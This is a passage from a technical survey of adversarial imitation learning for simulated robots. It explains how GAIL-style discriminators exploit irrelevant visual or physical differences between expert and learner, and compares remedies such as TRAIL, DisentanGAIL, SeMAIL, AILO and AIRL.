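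An alternative is to choose the relevant features directly. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills* (2018) gave GAIL's discriminator the positions of the objects and hid all information about the arm, while the policy still worked from camera images. The exact choice of object features made little difference as long as they carried enough information about the task. This approach would make a change in the arm's colour harmless, but it needs exact object positions, which are available from a simulator but not from a camera. TRAIL only requires the designer to identify uninformative moments, not to list every relevant object.

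### Stopping the learner's episodes early

TRAIL's other component is early stopping, which keeps success a reliable sign of the expert, as explained earlier. TRAIL restarts an episode once the discriminator's output has stayed above the episode's running median for ten steps in a row. The layout of the distractors stays nearly the same throughout an episode, so it shifts all the episode's logits by a similar amount and hardly changes their order. Because the rule compares outputs only within an episode, it can still detect progress when the discriminator's average output depends heavily on the layout, unless the output is so saturated that noise determines the order.

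Żołna and colleagues compared this adaptive rule with two others on lifting, putting a cube in a box and stacking with the Jaco arm. One stopped every episode after 50 steps, and the other used the true task reward to detect success. The true reward worked best, but the adaptive rule also reached human performance on all three tasks. A fixed limit could work very well when tuned, but no single value suited every task, and stacking results were very sensitive to the limit.

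On stacking, GAIL with the adaptive rule also beat an agent that trained on the true reward and had the same demonstrations in its memory. That agent never solved the task. The true reward stays at zero until one cube rests on the other, but the discriminator's output can rise as the arm gets closer, so a discriminator that responds to the right features can be more useful than the true reward.

Shorter episodes would not bring back the bias from episode endings described earlier if the implementation matched the published pseudocode. The pseudocode stores each transition without marking the end of an episode, and its formula always adds the predicted value of the next state. The critic would then value the last state as if the episode continued, so the learner would not be penalized for reaching the end of an episode.

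Early stopping was enough on the Jaco tasks, but the Sawyer tasks also needed the constraining sets. Early stopping keeps success useful for identifying the expert but doesn't remove the layouts, so a discriminator that can identify the expert from the layout alone still gains little accuracy by learning to recognize success.

### The role of data augmentation

Żołna and colleagues measured how much TRAIL's success depended on altering the discriminator's images. The scores below are approximate, and each is the best result in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over the runs.

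| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lifting with distractors | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting with distractors | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With distractors, TRAIL needed both augmentation and the constraint to reach 180. Augmentation alone gave 30, and the constraint alone gave 10. The constraint probably needs augmentation because the expert's constraining set is small. One hundred demonstrations with ten early frames each provide only 1,000 images, many nearly identical. Without augmentation, a network could memorise these images as exceptions and still use the layout in all others. Random changes to the images make such exceptions harder to learn.

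Small differences in these scores are probably noise. TRAIL scored higher with distractors than without them, and slightly higher on plain lifting without augmentation than with it, for no obvious reason. The gap between 180 and 30 is far too large to be noise.

The researchers tried several other ways to restrain the discriminator. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, improved GAIL slightly, but the agents still failed with distractors. Another version processed the images with a convolutional network whose random weights were fixed, and trained only a tiny classifier on top. It did reasonably well with distractors, and with early stopping it became the only method besides TRAIL to beat behavioural cloning. Random features presumably make the exact layout harder to extract. TRAIL still scored clearly higher, and Żołna and colleagues concluded that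 the random-feature version could still exploit spurious associations.

### Positive-unlabelled learning as a rival

Xu and Denil attribute the problem to how GAIL labels its data. GAIL treats everything the learner does as a negative example, even when the learner performs the task as well as the expert, which pushes the discriminator towards irrelevant features. They propose treating the learner's data as unlabelled, as a mixture of successes and failures that haven't been told apart.

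The mathematics comes from positive-unlabelled learning, a method for training classifiers without labelled negative examples. Suppose that a fraction η of the learner's data consists of successes that resemble the expert's. The loss on the failures alone is then the loss on all the learner's data minus the part due to the successes, which the expert's data can stand in for:

(1 − η) × loss on failures = E[−log(1 − D)] over learner data − η × E[−log(1 − D)] over expert data.

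The discriminator minimises this quantity plus η × E[−log D] over expert data. Setting the derivative to zero, as for ordinary GAIL, gives an optimal output of D = η p_E/p_L wherever this is below 1. For a block layout that appears in no demonstration, p_E is zero, so the optimal output is still zero. The discriminator can therefore still reduce its loss by memorising layouts, even with the changed labels.

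Much of the method's effect seems to come from a further rule. The true loss on failures can't be negative, but the estimate becomes negative when the discriminator separates the two datasets too well. Xu and Denil's algorithm then trains the discriminator in the opposite direction on this term. The effect resembles TRAIL's reversed loss, but the trigger is excessive separation on all the data instead of separation on chosen frames. Users therefore don't have to identify uninformative frames, though they still have to choose η. Xu and Denil found that a low value made the discriminator reject everything and a high value made it accept everything. They fixed η at 0.5, although the true fraction of successes rises as the learner improves.

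With this rule, the learner came close to the expert on lifting. On stacking, it did much better than augmented GAIL but did not master the task. The discriminator also continued to accept the held-out demonstrations. In another test, the distractors had different shapes in the expert's and learner's settings, so the discriminator could easily have told the two apart. The new method again beat GAIL. Xu and Denil did not compare it with TRAIL.

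### Later tests with recorded data

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced ORIL, an offline method that learns from a fixed collection of recordings without new practice. ORIL trains a classifier to separate about 160 to 300 demonstrations from thousands of unlabelled episodes, then uses the classifier's output as a reward to train a policy on the same recordings. The paper directly compared TRAIL's constraint on the first ten frames, positive-unlabelled learning, and general regularisation alone (augmentation and keeping half of the unlabelled data out of the classifier's training). It also tested a fixed reward of 1 for demonstrations and 0 for everything else, which is an offline form of the oracle test.

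The table gives average scores on two of the four Jaco tasks, over three runs. The maximum is 400.

| Source of the reward | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| True task reward | 312 | 300 |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | 214 | 257 |
| TRAIL's constraint | 224 | 178 |
| General regularisation only | 173 | 232 |
| Fixed reward of 1 or 0 | 58 | 208 |
| None (cloning the demonstrations) | 181 | 129 |

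TRAIL's constraint helped on the sliding task but hurt performance on stacking the banana, which the original TRAIL had done successfully. This conflicts with the original paper's claim that a constraining set which captures some forms of irrelevance will "always help in improving performance". One possible reason is that the demonstrations and the unlabelled episodes came from the same collection, so there was no shift in appearance for the constraint to correct. About a quarter of the recorded episodes were successful, and most of these remained unlabelled. Positive-unlabelled learning addresses this problem. The original TRAIL used early stopping to deal with successful learners, but the offline version did not include it. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues made positive-unlabelled learning the default because it did best overall.

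The fixed reward, which ignores behaviour, again did much worse than a learned one on the sliding task but came fairly close on stacking the banana. ORIL trains its policy to imitate recorded actions that the critic rates highly, so when the reward is poor it can still learn by something like behavioural cloning.

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, found further evidence that the policy algorithm matters. With the same learned reward, the algorithm used in ORIL scored reasonably high on all four tasks, while D4PG failed completely. D4PG learned something on every task when given the true reward. TRAIL's original experiments all used D4PG, so another algorithm might have been less affected by GAIL's faulty reward, although the agents in those experiments could collect new experience during training.

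Konyushkova and colleagues also found a simpler way to use early frames. They labelled the first part of every demonstration 0, the same as the unlabelled data, and only the later part 1. A discriminator that recognised demonstrations by their layout would mislabel all the early frames, so it has to learn what changes between the beginning and the end. A refined version, in which classifiers trained on separate halves of the data correct each other's labels, was among the best methods on all four tasks and often beat ORIL with its best regulariser. Both versions still need a cutoff between early and late frames, which the researchers chose using a small set of labelled episodes.

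All of this work has close ties to DeepMind. Żołna was an author of both offline studies, and Xu did the positive-unlabelled work during an internship there. The studies share the simulated Jaco arm and much of their method, so they are not independent replications. None of them used a real robot. A simulator renders expert and learner with the same camera and lighting unless someone changes them, whereas two real recording sessions would almost always differ in both. A constant difference in lighting would appear in the early frames, so TRAIL could learn to ignore it. Shadows that change as the arm moves would be harder to handle, because they would not appear in the first second of an episode.

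## Changed backgrounds, colours and viewpoints

When an imitator practises in a different room from the one where the demonstrations were recorded, the background, lighting or camera position will almost always differ. Several research teams have reproduced such differences in simulation by changing the images while keeping the task the same. Even small changes can greatly reduce an imitator's score. In one test, tilting the camera by 14 degrees reduced it by four-fifths.

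### Different videos behind the robot

*SeMAIL* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the plain backgrounds of Control Suite tasks with greyscale videos from a "driving car" category. The expert performed in front of eight videos, and the learner practised in front of eight others. Every method received ten demonstrations.

One of the methods, V-MAIL, learns a model of the environment from images and trains the policy inside it. The model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, from which it must rebuild the whole image, including the background. V-MAIL's discriminator compares these latent states. DA-DAC combines Kostrikov and colleagues' method with data augmentation. DisentanGAIL limits what the discriminator can learn about the setting. SeMAIL is the team's own method.

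The scores below run from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the expert.

| Method | Walker Run | Cheetah Run | Finger Spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-MAIL | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| DA-DAC | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| DisentanGAIL | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.47 |
| SeMAIL | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| SeMAIL without its action assumption | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| SeMAIL without background-only reconstruction | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

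DisentanGAIL's policy had an advantage that helps explain its odd result of 1.47. It received the simulator's true state, while the other policies worked from images. The expert had also learned from images and scored only about 332 out of a possible 1,000 on Finger Spin, which left plenty of room to beat it.

V-MAIL also scored far below the expert when expert and learner shared the same videos. Its final score was 155 on Walker Run, against 540 for the expert, and 3 on Finger Spin, against 332. Moving backgrounds therefore hurt performance even without a systematic domain shift, perhaps because the latent state had to encode the video as well as the robot. The effect of the shift is hard to measure, because Wan and colleagues report final scores for the shared videos but the best scores reached for the different ones.

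They also measured the discriminator's output on Cheetah Run with different videos. It gave V-MAIL's behaviour a probability near zero of coming from the expert, and SeMAIL's a probability near 0.5. The theory predicts this if V-MAIL's discriminator relies on the background. But V-MAIL's cheetah also ran badly, so the discriminator could have been responding to its running instead. To separate the two explanations, one could show the expert in front of the learner's videos and check whether the output stays near zero, much as Żołna and colleagues tested their discriminator on held-out demonstrations.

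### How SeMAIL separates robot and background

SeMAIL assumes that the relevant part of an image responds to the learner's actions and that the distractors do not. It splits the latent state into a task part, z⁺, and a background part, z⁻, and trains a separate model for each. The task model predicts the next z⁺ from the current z⁺ and the action, while the background model predicts the next z⁻ from the current z⁻ alone. The background model can therefore predict a passing car, which looks the same whatever the walker does, but not a leg that moves in response to a torque. The two parts together must rebuild the image. The policy and the discriminator receive only z⁺, so the discriminator should have no access to the videos.

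When Wan and colleagues gave the action to both models, the background model reconstructed the robot and the task model contained no task information. Scores dropped to V-MAIL's level on two of the three tasks. With the action available to both models, nothing in the training determines which one should represent the robot.

Another training term makes the background part rebuild as much of the image as it can by itself, which discourages the task part from absorbing the background. This term helped greatly on Cheetah Run but more than halved the score on Walker Run. Wan and colleagues suspect that without it, the task part keeps more information, which may sometimes be useful.

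The action assumption fits a video playing behind a robot well, but other differences violate it. A robot's shadow and the colour of its body both move with its actions, so SeMAIL would probably not help with Żołna and colleagues' differently coloured robot. Another car on the road doesn't respond to the learner's steering, yet a driver must not ignore it. SeMAIL also needs the expert's actions, so it cannot learn from video alone.

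### A tilted camera and a changed colour

*Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, which introduced DisentanGAIL, tests the shift itself more cleanly. Its experiments include an ordinary adversarial imitator with no protection against domain differences. On Reacher, in which an arm has to touch a target, this imitator scored 0.988 when expert and learner were filmed in the same way and 0.200 when the camera was tilted by 14.1 degrees. On Inverted Pendulum, in which a cart balances a pole, a change of colour reduced its score from 1.018 to 0.677.

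The set-up rules out several other explanations for the failure. Only the discriminator worked from images, so the policy cannot have failed because of difficulty processing them. Episodes had a fixed length, which removes the bias from episode endings. The reward was the discriminator's logit, so the saturation of GAIL's original reward cannot explain the failure. The demonstrations were not scarce, since they contained 10,000 images, or about 200 episodes.

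A constant offset cancels under these conditions in the idealised case described earlier. The large drop on Reacher therefore suggests that the discriminator learned the camera angle and little about the arm's movement. This evidence is indirect, because tilting the camera changes how every posture looks and so the angle is not an independent feature.

### Gradient reversal

An early remedy is to train the discriminator's image features so that they do not reveal the setting. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, did this with gradient reversal, a technique from computer vision. Their discriminator has three parts:

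1. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of features.
2. A behaviour classifier receives the features of two images, four time steps apart, and predicts whether they show expert behaviour. Its output is the learner's reward.
3. A domain classifier receives the features of one image and predicts whether it comes from the expert's setting or the learner's.

Both classifiers train normally. But when the domain classifier's error signal reaches the feature extractor, its sign is flipped, so an update that would have made the setting easier to recognise makes it harder. The extractor in effect minimises

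behaviour loss − λ × domain loss,

where λ sets the strength of the reversal. If λ is too small, the features still reveal the setting. If it is too large, training destroys the information about behaviour too.

The method also needs recordings of unskilled behaviour in the expert's setting. Without them, all the images from that setting, and no others, would show expert behaviour. Both classifiers would then predict the same label, and the extractor could not help one without helping the other.

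Stadie and colleagues tested a learner on three simple tasks. In Reacher and a task of moving a point to a target, the camera angles differed by about 40 degrees and the target's colour changed. The length of the arm also changed in Reacher. In the third task, balancing a pendulum, only the pendulum's colour changed. The learner reached reasonable policies on all three tasks, and removing the domain classifier hurt performance on each. Using two images instead of one made only a slight difference.

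Even with the reversal, the final score on the point task fell roughly in proportion to the camera angle. On the pendulum task, learning failed altogether when the camera moved. Stadie and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a target in the image, which left too little information in the features that remained after the reversal.

### Limiting information without removing it

DisentanGAIL replaces the domain classifier with a limit on mutual information, which measures in bits how much the features reveal about the setting. With equal numbers of images from two settings, mutual information can be at most 1 bit, which means the setting can be identified from the features with certainty.

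Limiting the information that features carry about the setting to zero can make learning impossible. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* gives a small example. Each observation consists of two binary values, one for the setting and one for whether the agent is at its target. The expert is at the target in four of its six observations and the learner in one of six. An observation at the target therefore comes from the expert's setting with probability 4/5, and any other observation with probability 2/7. Because being at the target gives some information about the setting, features with no information about the setting could not show whether the agent is at its target.

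The useful value reveals about 0.2 bits in this example, while the setting itself reveals the full 1 bit. A limit between them would let the discriminator use the target and stop it from relying on the setting alone. DisentanGAIL applies two limits:

- On expert and learner images, the features may contain up to 0.99 bits.
- On images of random behaviour from both settings, they may contain only 0.001 bits. Neither agent is attempting the task there, so almost anything that separates the two sets is irrelevant.

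The 0.99-bit limit is loose on paper. Features at that limit could still identify the setting correctly about 99.9% of the time. It helped in practice, though, and the limit on random behaviour added a good deal more:

| Version | Reacher, tilted camera | Pendulum, changed colour |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.200 | 0.677 |
| Gradient reversal in the same model | 0.550 | 0.826 |
| 0.99-bit limit only | 0.586 | 0.794 |
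| Both limits | 0.885 | 0.894 |

Lowering the limit from 0.99 to values as low as 0.25 made little difference. At 0.01, the scores fell to 0.652 and 0.589, so on the pendulum a limit this close to zero was worse than no protection. This agrees with the argument against a limit of zero.

DisentanGAIL also coped with new static backgrounds. A darker floor in a hopping task lowered its score from 0.749 to 0.709, and a differently coloured table and floor in a pushing task lowered it from 0.901 to 0.835. The expert and learner had different bodies in all of these runs. In Wan and colleagues' tests with moving video backgrounds, DisentanGAIL scored only 0.27 on the walker and 0.19 on the cheetah. Videos change from frame to frame, so the learner has much more to ignore. It also had only ten demonstrations in those tests, compared with 50 to 100 in the static-background tests.

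### Later ways of aligning the images

Choi, Han and colleagues argued in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation* (2023) that gradient reversal and DisentanGAIL leave too much information about the setting in the features. They plotted the features both methods learned for Reacher arms with different numbers of joints. With gradient reversal, the features of random behaviour from the two settings formed separate clusters when they should have overlapped. Such plots compress many dimensions into two, so they are suggestive at best.

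D3IL extracts separate features for setting and behaviour and recombines them into new images. Combining the learner's setting with the expert's behaviour produces an artificial image of the expert in the learner's surroundings, which a new discriminator can compare with the learner's own images. D3IL clearly beat two earlier methods on four tasks with changed colours or camera angles.

The new discriminator was essential. When Choi and colleagues instead took the reward from the classifier used to train the features, the score on the recoloured pendulum dropped from 1,000 to 293. That classifier had learned to tell the expert from random behaviour, which is of little use once the learner does better than random. Hiding the setting therefore solves only part of the problem, because the reward must also adapt as the learner improves.

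Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, blame image sequences for the mismatch between features from different settings. In their plots, features of four-image sequences from two settings did not line up even when the agents had similar positions and speeds. Their method aligns the features of single images first, then those of sequences. Gradient reversal and DisentanGAIL also apply their constraints to single images, so the method is new mainly in combining the two steps and in how it aligns the features.

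*State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025) aligns features only among images that share the same task-relevant information. This avoids the difficulty in the target example, because the method compares an expert at the target with a learner at the target. The method builds on DAgger, in which the expert remains available during training, so the paper does not show how the same idea would affect GAIL.

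Another option is to change the images before any network receives them. Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, convert video into events. A pixel with brightness I_t registers an event when

|log I_t − log I_{t−1}| ≥ C,

where C is a fixed threshold. If the learner's room is twice as bright, both logarithms rise by log 2 and the difference stays the same. A uniform change of lighting therefore disappears without any training or recordings of random behaviour. Ramazzina and colleagues report robust imitation under changes of lighting and colour on Control Suite tasks and with a simulated robot hand.

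However, events do not remove every background. The method shifts one of the two frames by a pixel to keep stationary objects from vanishing completely, so strong edges in a stationary background can also produce events. A moving video like Wan and colleagues' would produce them constantly.

### GAIfO in a simulated car

In *VOILA*, Karnan, Warnell and colleagues (2021) tested GAIfO on a simulated driving task. The car had to follow a straight road and avoid parked cars, guided by video from a human driver. GAIfO trained on two stretches of road and imitated the driver on both when the driver's video and the car's camera had the same viewpoint. When the viewpoints differed, it failed on one of the two stretches and on the roads it had not trained on.

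VOILA, the team's own method, succeeded on the training roads and on ten new ones despite the change of viewpoint, after 100,000 training steps compared with a million for GAIfO. But VOILA uses a hand-made reward rather than a discriminator. The reward counts how many distinctive points, such as corners, match between the learner's image and the most similar image in the demonstration, and subtracts 10 for a crash. The matching algorithms were designed to tolerate changes of viewpoint. The comparison shows that a good hand-made reward can beat a learned one, but GAIfO's results with and without the change are better evidence about GAIfO.

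Image compression may have affected even those results. Both methods received images compressed by a network trained only on images from the learner's camera. The network may have compressed the expert's unfamiliar views in a distinctive way, which would have made them easier for GAIfO's discriminator to recognise.

Karnan and colleagues also trained VOILA on a real wheeled robot from a phone video. The video was recorded about four feet above the floor, while the robot's camera was less than a foot above it. The robot learned to patrol a hallway within an hour. They did not run GAIfO on the robot.

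### Scenes that change after training

In all of these tests, the learner practises in the changed setting. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, instead kept each task's scene fixed during training and then tested the finished policy in altered versions of it. In their eight tasks, a robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around a two-dimensional world. For each task, the learner received ten demonstrations from the same scene it practised in.

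The scores below are averages over all tasks, where 1 is a perfect demonstrator.

| Test scene | GAIL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the demonstrations | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Objects moved slightly | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| New shapes | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| New colours | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| New layout | 0.22 | 0.14 |

GAIL's drop under new colours resembles the results with changed backgrounds, but it happened because the policy had never learned what to do with other colours, not because the reward was misled. The discriminator only compared recordings and attempts from the same scene, so the block colours were identical in both and added no offset to the reward. The reward was good enough for GAIL to reach 0.72 in that scene, and the discriminator played no part in the later tests. Behavioural cloning, which has no discriminator, failed in the same way.

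The policies' mistakes fit this account. With new colours, the robot often froze or moved in the wrong direction. In one task, it drove through a similar arc wherever it started. Several tasks require the robot to sort or match blocks by colour, so some of the loss under new colours does not come from a failure to ignore irrelevant features.

The figures do not show that GAIL handles new colours worse than cloning. Scores on the new colours vary widely between tasks, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.30. Toyer and colleagues also trained the cloned policy, but not GAIL's, on randomly altered images, because the alterations made GAIL unstable. Without them, cloning scored 0.33.

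In MAGICAL, GAIL's score in the original scene fell from 0.72 to 0.44 when Toyer and colleagues stopped altering the discriminator's images. The expert and learner shared the same scene, so the drop probably came from the discriminator memorising details of the ten demonstrations.

Stadie and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same tasks. A policy trained with matching demonstrations failed badly when they changed the camera or colour, but a learner that practised in the changed setting with gradient reversal succeeded. Gradient reversal would not have helped the transferred policy, which had been trained with a sound reward but needed practice with other views.

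## Changed physics and changed bodies

A heavier body or weaker gravity, unlike a different floor colour, can make some demonstrated movements impossible. These differences are also harder to hide from the discriminator because they appear in the movement itself.

### Movements the learner cannot make

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022), in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, give the example of an expert that crosses a grid diagonally and a learner that can move only horizontally or vertically. On a five-by-five grid, the expert makes four moves and visits five cells. The learner needs at least eight moves and visits nine cells. The learner's closest match is a staircase through the expert's five cells and four cells next to them.

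GAIfO's discriminator compares pairs of consecutive states. None of the learner's moves occurs in the demonstrations, so the optimal discriminator gives D = 0 to all of them. A route along two edges of the grid gets the same score as the staircase, even though it shares only its first and last cells with the expert's path. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.69, its maximum, for both routes.

A discriminator that compared single cells could distinguish the two routes. If every visited cell counts equally, the divergence is 0.19 for the staircase and 0.49 for the edge route. But single cells don't show the direction of travel, so walking back and forth along the staircase would score almost as well as walking to the goal.

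Weaker gravity creates the same problem for a hopping robot. While the robot is in the air, its joint torques cannot change how fast its centre of mass falls. With time steps of 0.01 seconds, its vertical velocity changes by about 0.1 metres per second at each step under normal gravity and by about 0.05 under half gravity, so two consecutive states from the flight phase are enough to identify which gravity applies. But a learner with strong enough motors can compensate for extra mass by using larger torques.

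Matching the expert may be the wrong goal even where the learner can do it. When Gangwani and colleagues doubled the friction in the simulated walker's joints, an agent trained with that friction on the true reward scored 13% more than the expert had with normal friction, so a perfect copy of the expert's movements would have scored less than that agent.

### Doubled mass, doubled friction and halved gravity

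Gangwani and colleagues trained experts on five Gym tasks under normal physics, then trained the learner with twice the mass, twice the joint friction or half the gravity. The learner received 50 expert transitions, or 1,000 for Humanoid. GAIfO's discriminator had a gradient penalty.

Each cell below lists GAIfO's score, followed by the score of an agent trained on the true reward under the same changed physics. Both are fractions of the expert's score under normal physics.

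| Task | Doubled mass | Doubled joint friction | Halved gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.34 / 0.67 | 0.41 / 1.06 | 0.52 / 0.78 |
| Walker | 0.13 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 1.13 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Hopper | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.86 |
| Ant | 0.69 / 1.04 | 0.09 / 0.83 | 0.03 / 0.75 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 / 0.48 | 0.57 / 0.71 | 0.18 / 0.32 |

The second number matters because a heavier robot may do worse for reasons unrelated to imitation. GAIfO reached at least 80% of that number in four of the fifteen cases and less than 20% in four others. All of these shifts are large, a factor of two, but the harm ranges from none to near-total failure, so the size of a change in a physical constant is a poor guide to how much GAIfO's performance will drop.

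Which movements are possible does not fully explain the pattern either. In Hopper and Walker, the learner did better with halved gravity than with doubled mass, although halved gravity should be the worst case because the learner cannot compensate for it in the air. One possible reason is that the gradient penalty kept the discriminator from exploiting a velocity difference as small as 0.05 metres per second. Another is that these tasks usually end when the robot falls, so part of the score may come from the survival bonus described earlier. In HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length, GAIfO reached only 39% to 67% of the reward-trained agent's score.

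The failures on Ant are hard to interpret. With halved gravity, none of the four imitation methods in the main comparison scored above 0.13, so the comparison of transitions may not be the cause. Scarce demonstrations cannot fully explain the low scores, because 50 transitions were enough to score 0.69 with doubled mass.

A test on Walker gives better evidence that the shift itself hurts performance. Gangwani and colleagues raised the learner's mass or friction in stages, starting from the expert's value, and GAIfO's score fell as the gap widened. They attribute this to the difficulty of matching transitions across different physics, and argue that a powerful discriminator could reach perfect accuracy. But they report scores, not the discriminator's accuracy, so this mechanism is an inference.

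If infeasible transitions are the problem, comparing single states instead of transitions should help. VAIL, a GAIL variant with a variational bottleneck, compared single states in these tests. It scored higher than GAIfO in eight cases, lower in six, and the same in one. The bottleneck may account for some of the gains, so the benefit of comparing single states remains uncertain.

### An intermediate expert

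Gangwani and colleagues' own method, AILO, replaces the expert with a policy that obeys the learner's physics. They call this policy the advisor.

1. Before any practice, a network trains on the expert's transitions to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. It does this well only for transitions like those it has seen. A score of exp(−λ × squared error) is therefore near 1 for expert-like transitions and falls towards 0 for others.
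2. The advisor learns to choose, from each expert state, an action whose result under the learner's physics gets a high score. On the grid, it would step to a cell beside the next diagonal cell.
3. The learner trains adversarially to match the expert's states paired with the advisor's actions.

The score in step 1 falls gradually with distance, so a transition close to the expert's scores higher than a distant one, whereas an optimal GAIfO discriminator would give both zero. The advisor cannot replace the learner, because it plans only one step ahead and has access only to the expert's states. On the heavy walker, the advisor scored 0.07 and the learner it guided scored 0.50.

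AILO beat GAIfO in eleven of the fifteen cases. The largest gains were on the heavy walker, from 0.13 to 0.50, and on HalfCheetah with doubled friction, from 0.41 to 0.82. AILO does not remove the mismatch entirely, because the states in step 3 still come from the expert. If they include a running speed that the learner cannot reach, the discriminator can use speed to identify the learner.

### Policies tested at other gravities

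Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, studied a shift in gravity between training and testing. Their learner trained at 50% and 150% of normal gravity, with 50 demonstrations from a separate expert at each. They then tested the policy at 21 gravities from 50% to 150%. The GAIL baselines used a gradient penalty and either one discriminator for the pooled data or a separate one for each training gravity. Versions that leave actions out of the discriminator's input correspond to GAIfO.

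The table gives the average score over the 21 gravities, followed by the worst. RIME is the team's own method.

| Method | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, pooled | 3,287 / 1,257 | 3,689 / 2,998 |
| RIME | 4,577 / 4,261 | 4,269 / 3,712 |
| GAIfO, pooled | 3,551 / 1,808 | 3,447 / 2,852 |
| RIME without actions | 3,768 / 3,331 | 4,248 / 3,786 |

The GAIfO version of the walker did well near the two training gravities and badly around normal gravity, which it had not trained on. On Ant, all the versions without actions, including RIME's, failed to learn.

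These results provide little evidence about misleading rewards, because the learner in the baselines had demonstrations from every gravity setting it practised in. The low scores reflect a policy that did not generalise, as with new colours in the MAGICAL benchmark.

These results give some idea of how large a gap a GAIL policy can bridge. A Hopper policy trained at a single gravity worked only in a very narrow range around it, while Ant was much less sensitive. When pooled GAIL trained at 50% and 150% of normal gravity, its worst Hopper score was 959. Adding practice and demonstrations at normal gravity raised it to 2,290, so Hopper could handle gaps of 50 percentage points between training gravities but not a gap of 100. Walker's worst score also doubled, to 2,544, but was still far below its average of 4,550.

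RIME trains a discriminator for every combination of learner gravity and expert gravity, including a learner at 150% with an expert at 50%. The reward for each state-action pair is the lowest that any of these discriminators gives. If the mismatched discriminators had separated learner from expert perfectly by gravity, that reward would have been close to zero for any behaviour. Yet RIME learned well on HalfCheetah, where a survival bonus cannot help. A threefold difference in gravity therefore does not seem to make a regularised discriminator useless, although Chae and colleagues did not measure this directly.

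### Reversed forces and tilted gravity

*ADAIL* (Lu and Tompson, 2020) combines both problems. The learner had 16 demonstrations collected under one set of physical conditions but practised under many. The method adds a network to GAIL that estimates the current physics from the learner's recent experience and passes the estimate to the policy. It also uses gradient reversal to discourage the discriminator from using features that reveal the physics.

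On CartPole, the expert's pushes had a force of 1, and the learner's ranged from −1 to 1. With a negative force, a push to the left moves the cart to the right. GAIL trained on the same range of forces worked when the force was positive and failed when it was negative, while ADAIL did equally well in both cases.

At a force of −1, the learner can still reproduce every expert transition by pushing the other way. GAIfO's discriminator would not distinguish the learner from the expert, but GAIL's, which also takes actions as input, would treat the correct push as a mistake. Cheng and colleagues proved that the two methods are nearly equivalent when the learner and expert share the same dynamics, but that near-equivalence does not hold here because the dynamics differ.

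However, the CartPole result does not show that GAIL's discriminator caused the failure. The policy observes the position and speed of the cart and pole, which do not reveal which way the force acts, so a policy with no memory cannot balance the pole under both directions, even with a perfect reward. ADAIL's policy also receives an estimate of the force. When Lu and Tompson replaced that estimate with random values, the policy failed across the whole range. The survival bonus in the reward −log(1 − D) may also have contributed to ADAIL's success.

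The test on Hopper used smaller shifts. Friction varied by up to 25% from the expert's value, and the robot was subject to a sideways acceleration of up to 1 metre per second squared, equivalent to a slope of about six degrees. GAIL trained across this range scored 2,160 on average without gradient reversal and 2,454 with it. The standard deviations were 612 and 431, so the 14% gain is at most weak evidence that gradient reversal helps.

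HalfCheetah faced a sideways pull three times as strong, equivalent to a slope of about 17 degrees, and friction between zero and four times the expert's value. GAIL handled some of these conditions but did not reach the demonstrated performance even under the expert's own physics. Lu and Tompson say that a discriminator may use the physics to identify the expert. They test this idea only by comparing results with and without gradient reversal, and do not examine the discriminator's outputs.

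### Transferring a reward instead of a policy

Another option is to recover the expert's goal and train a new policy for it under the new physics. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL, shows why an ordinary learned reward may fail when the physics changes.

Many different rewards lead to the same best policy. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition from s to s′ does not change which policy is best, because the additions cancel over an episode except at the two ends. But if the learned reward takes the state and action as input, its Φ(s′) term predicts where the action leads under the old physics. When the physics changes, the prediction is wrong and the additions no longer cancel.

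AIRL deals with this by giving the discriminator a fixed structure:

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h can absorb the additions that depend on the physics, and g depends only on the current state. Fu and colleagues prove that the best g equals the true reward up to a constant if the physics is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment connects its states in a suitable way. After training, one discards h and uses g to train a new policy in the changed environment.

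In one test, the experimenters shrank and disabled two of the four legs of a simulated ant. The original ant ran sideways, but the damaged one had to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs. An agent trained on AIRL's learned reward scored 130 with the damaged ant, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy had been near-optimal on the intact ant, but when transferred to the damaged one it scored −59 and did not move forward. In a second test, they moved a wall in a maze from one side to the other. GAIL's policy headed for the old route, which was now blocked.

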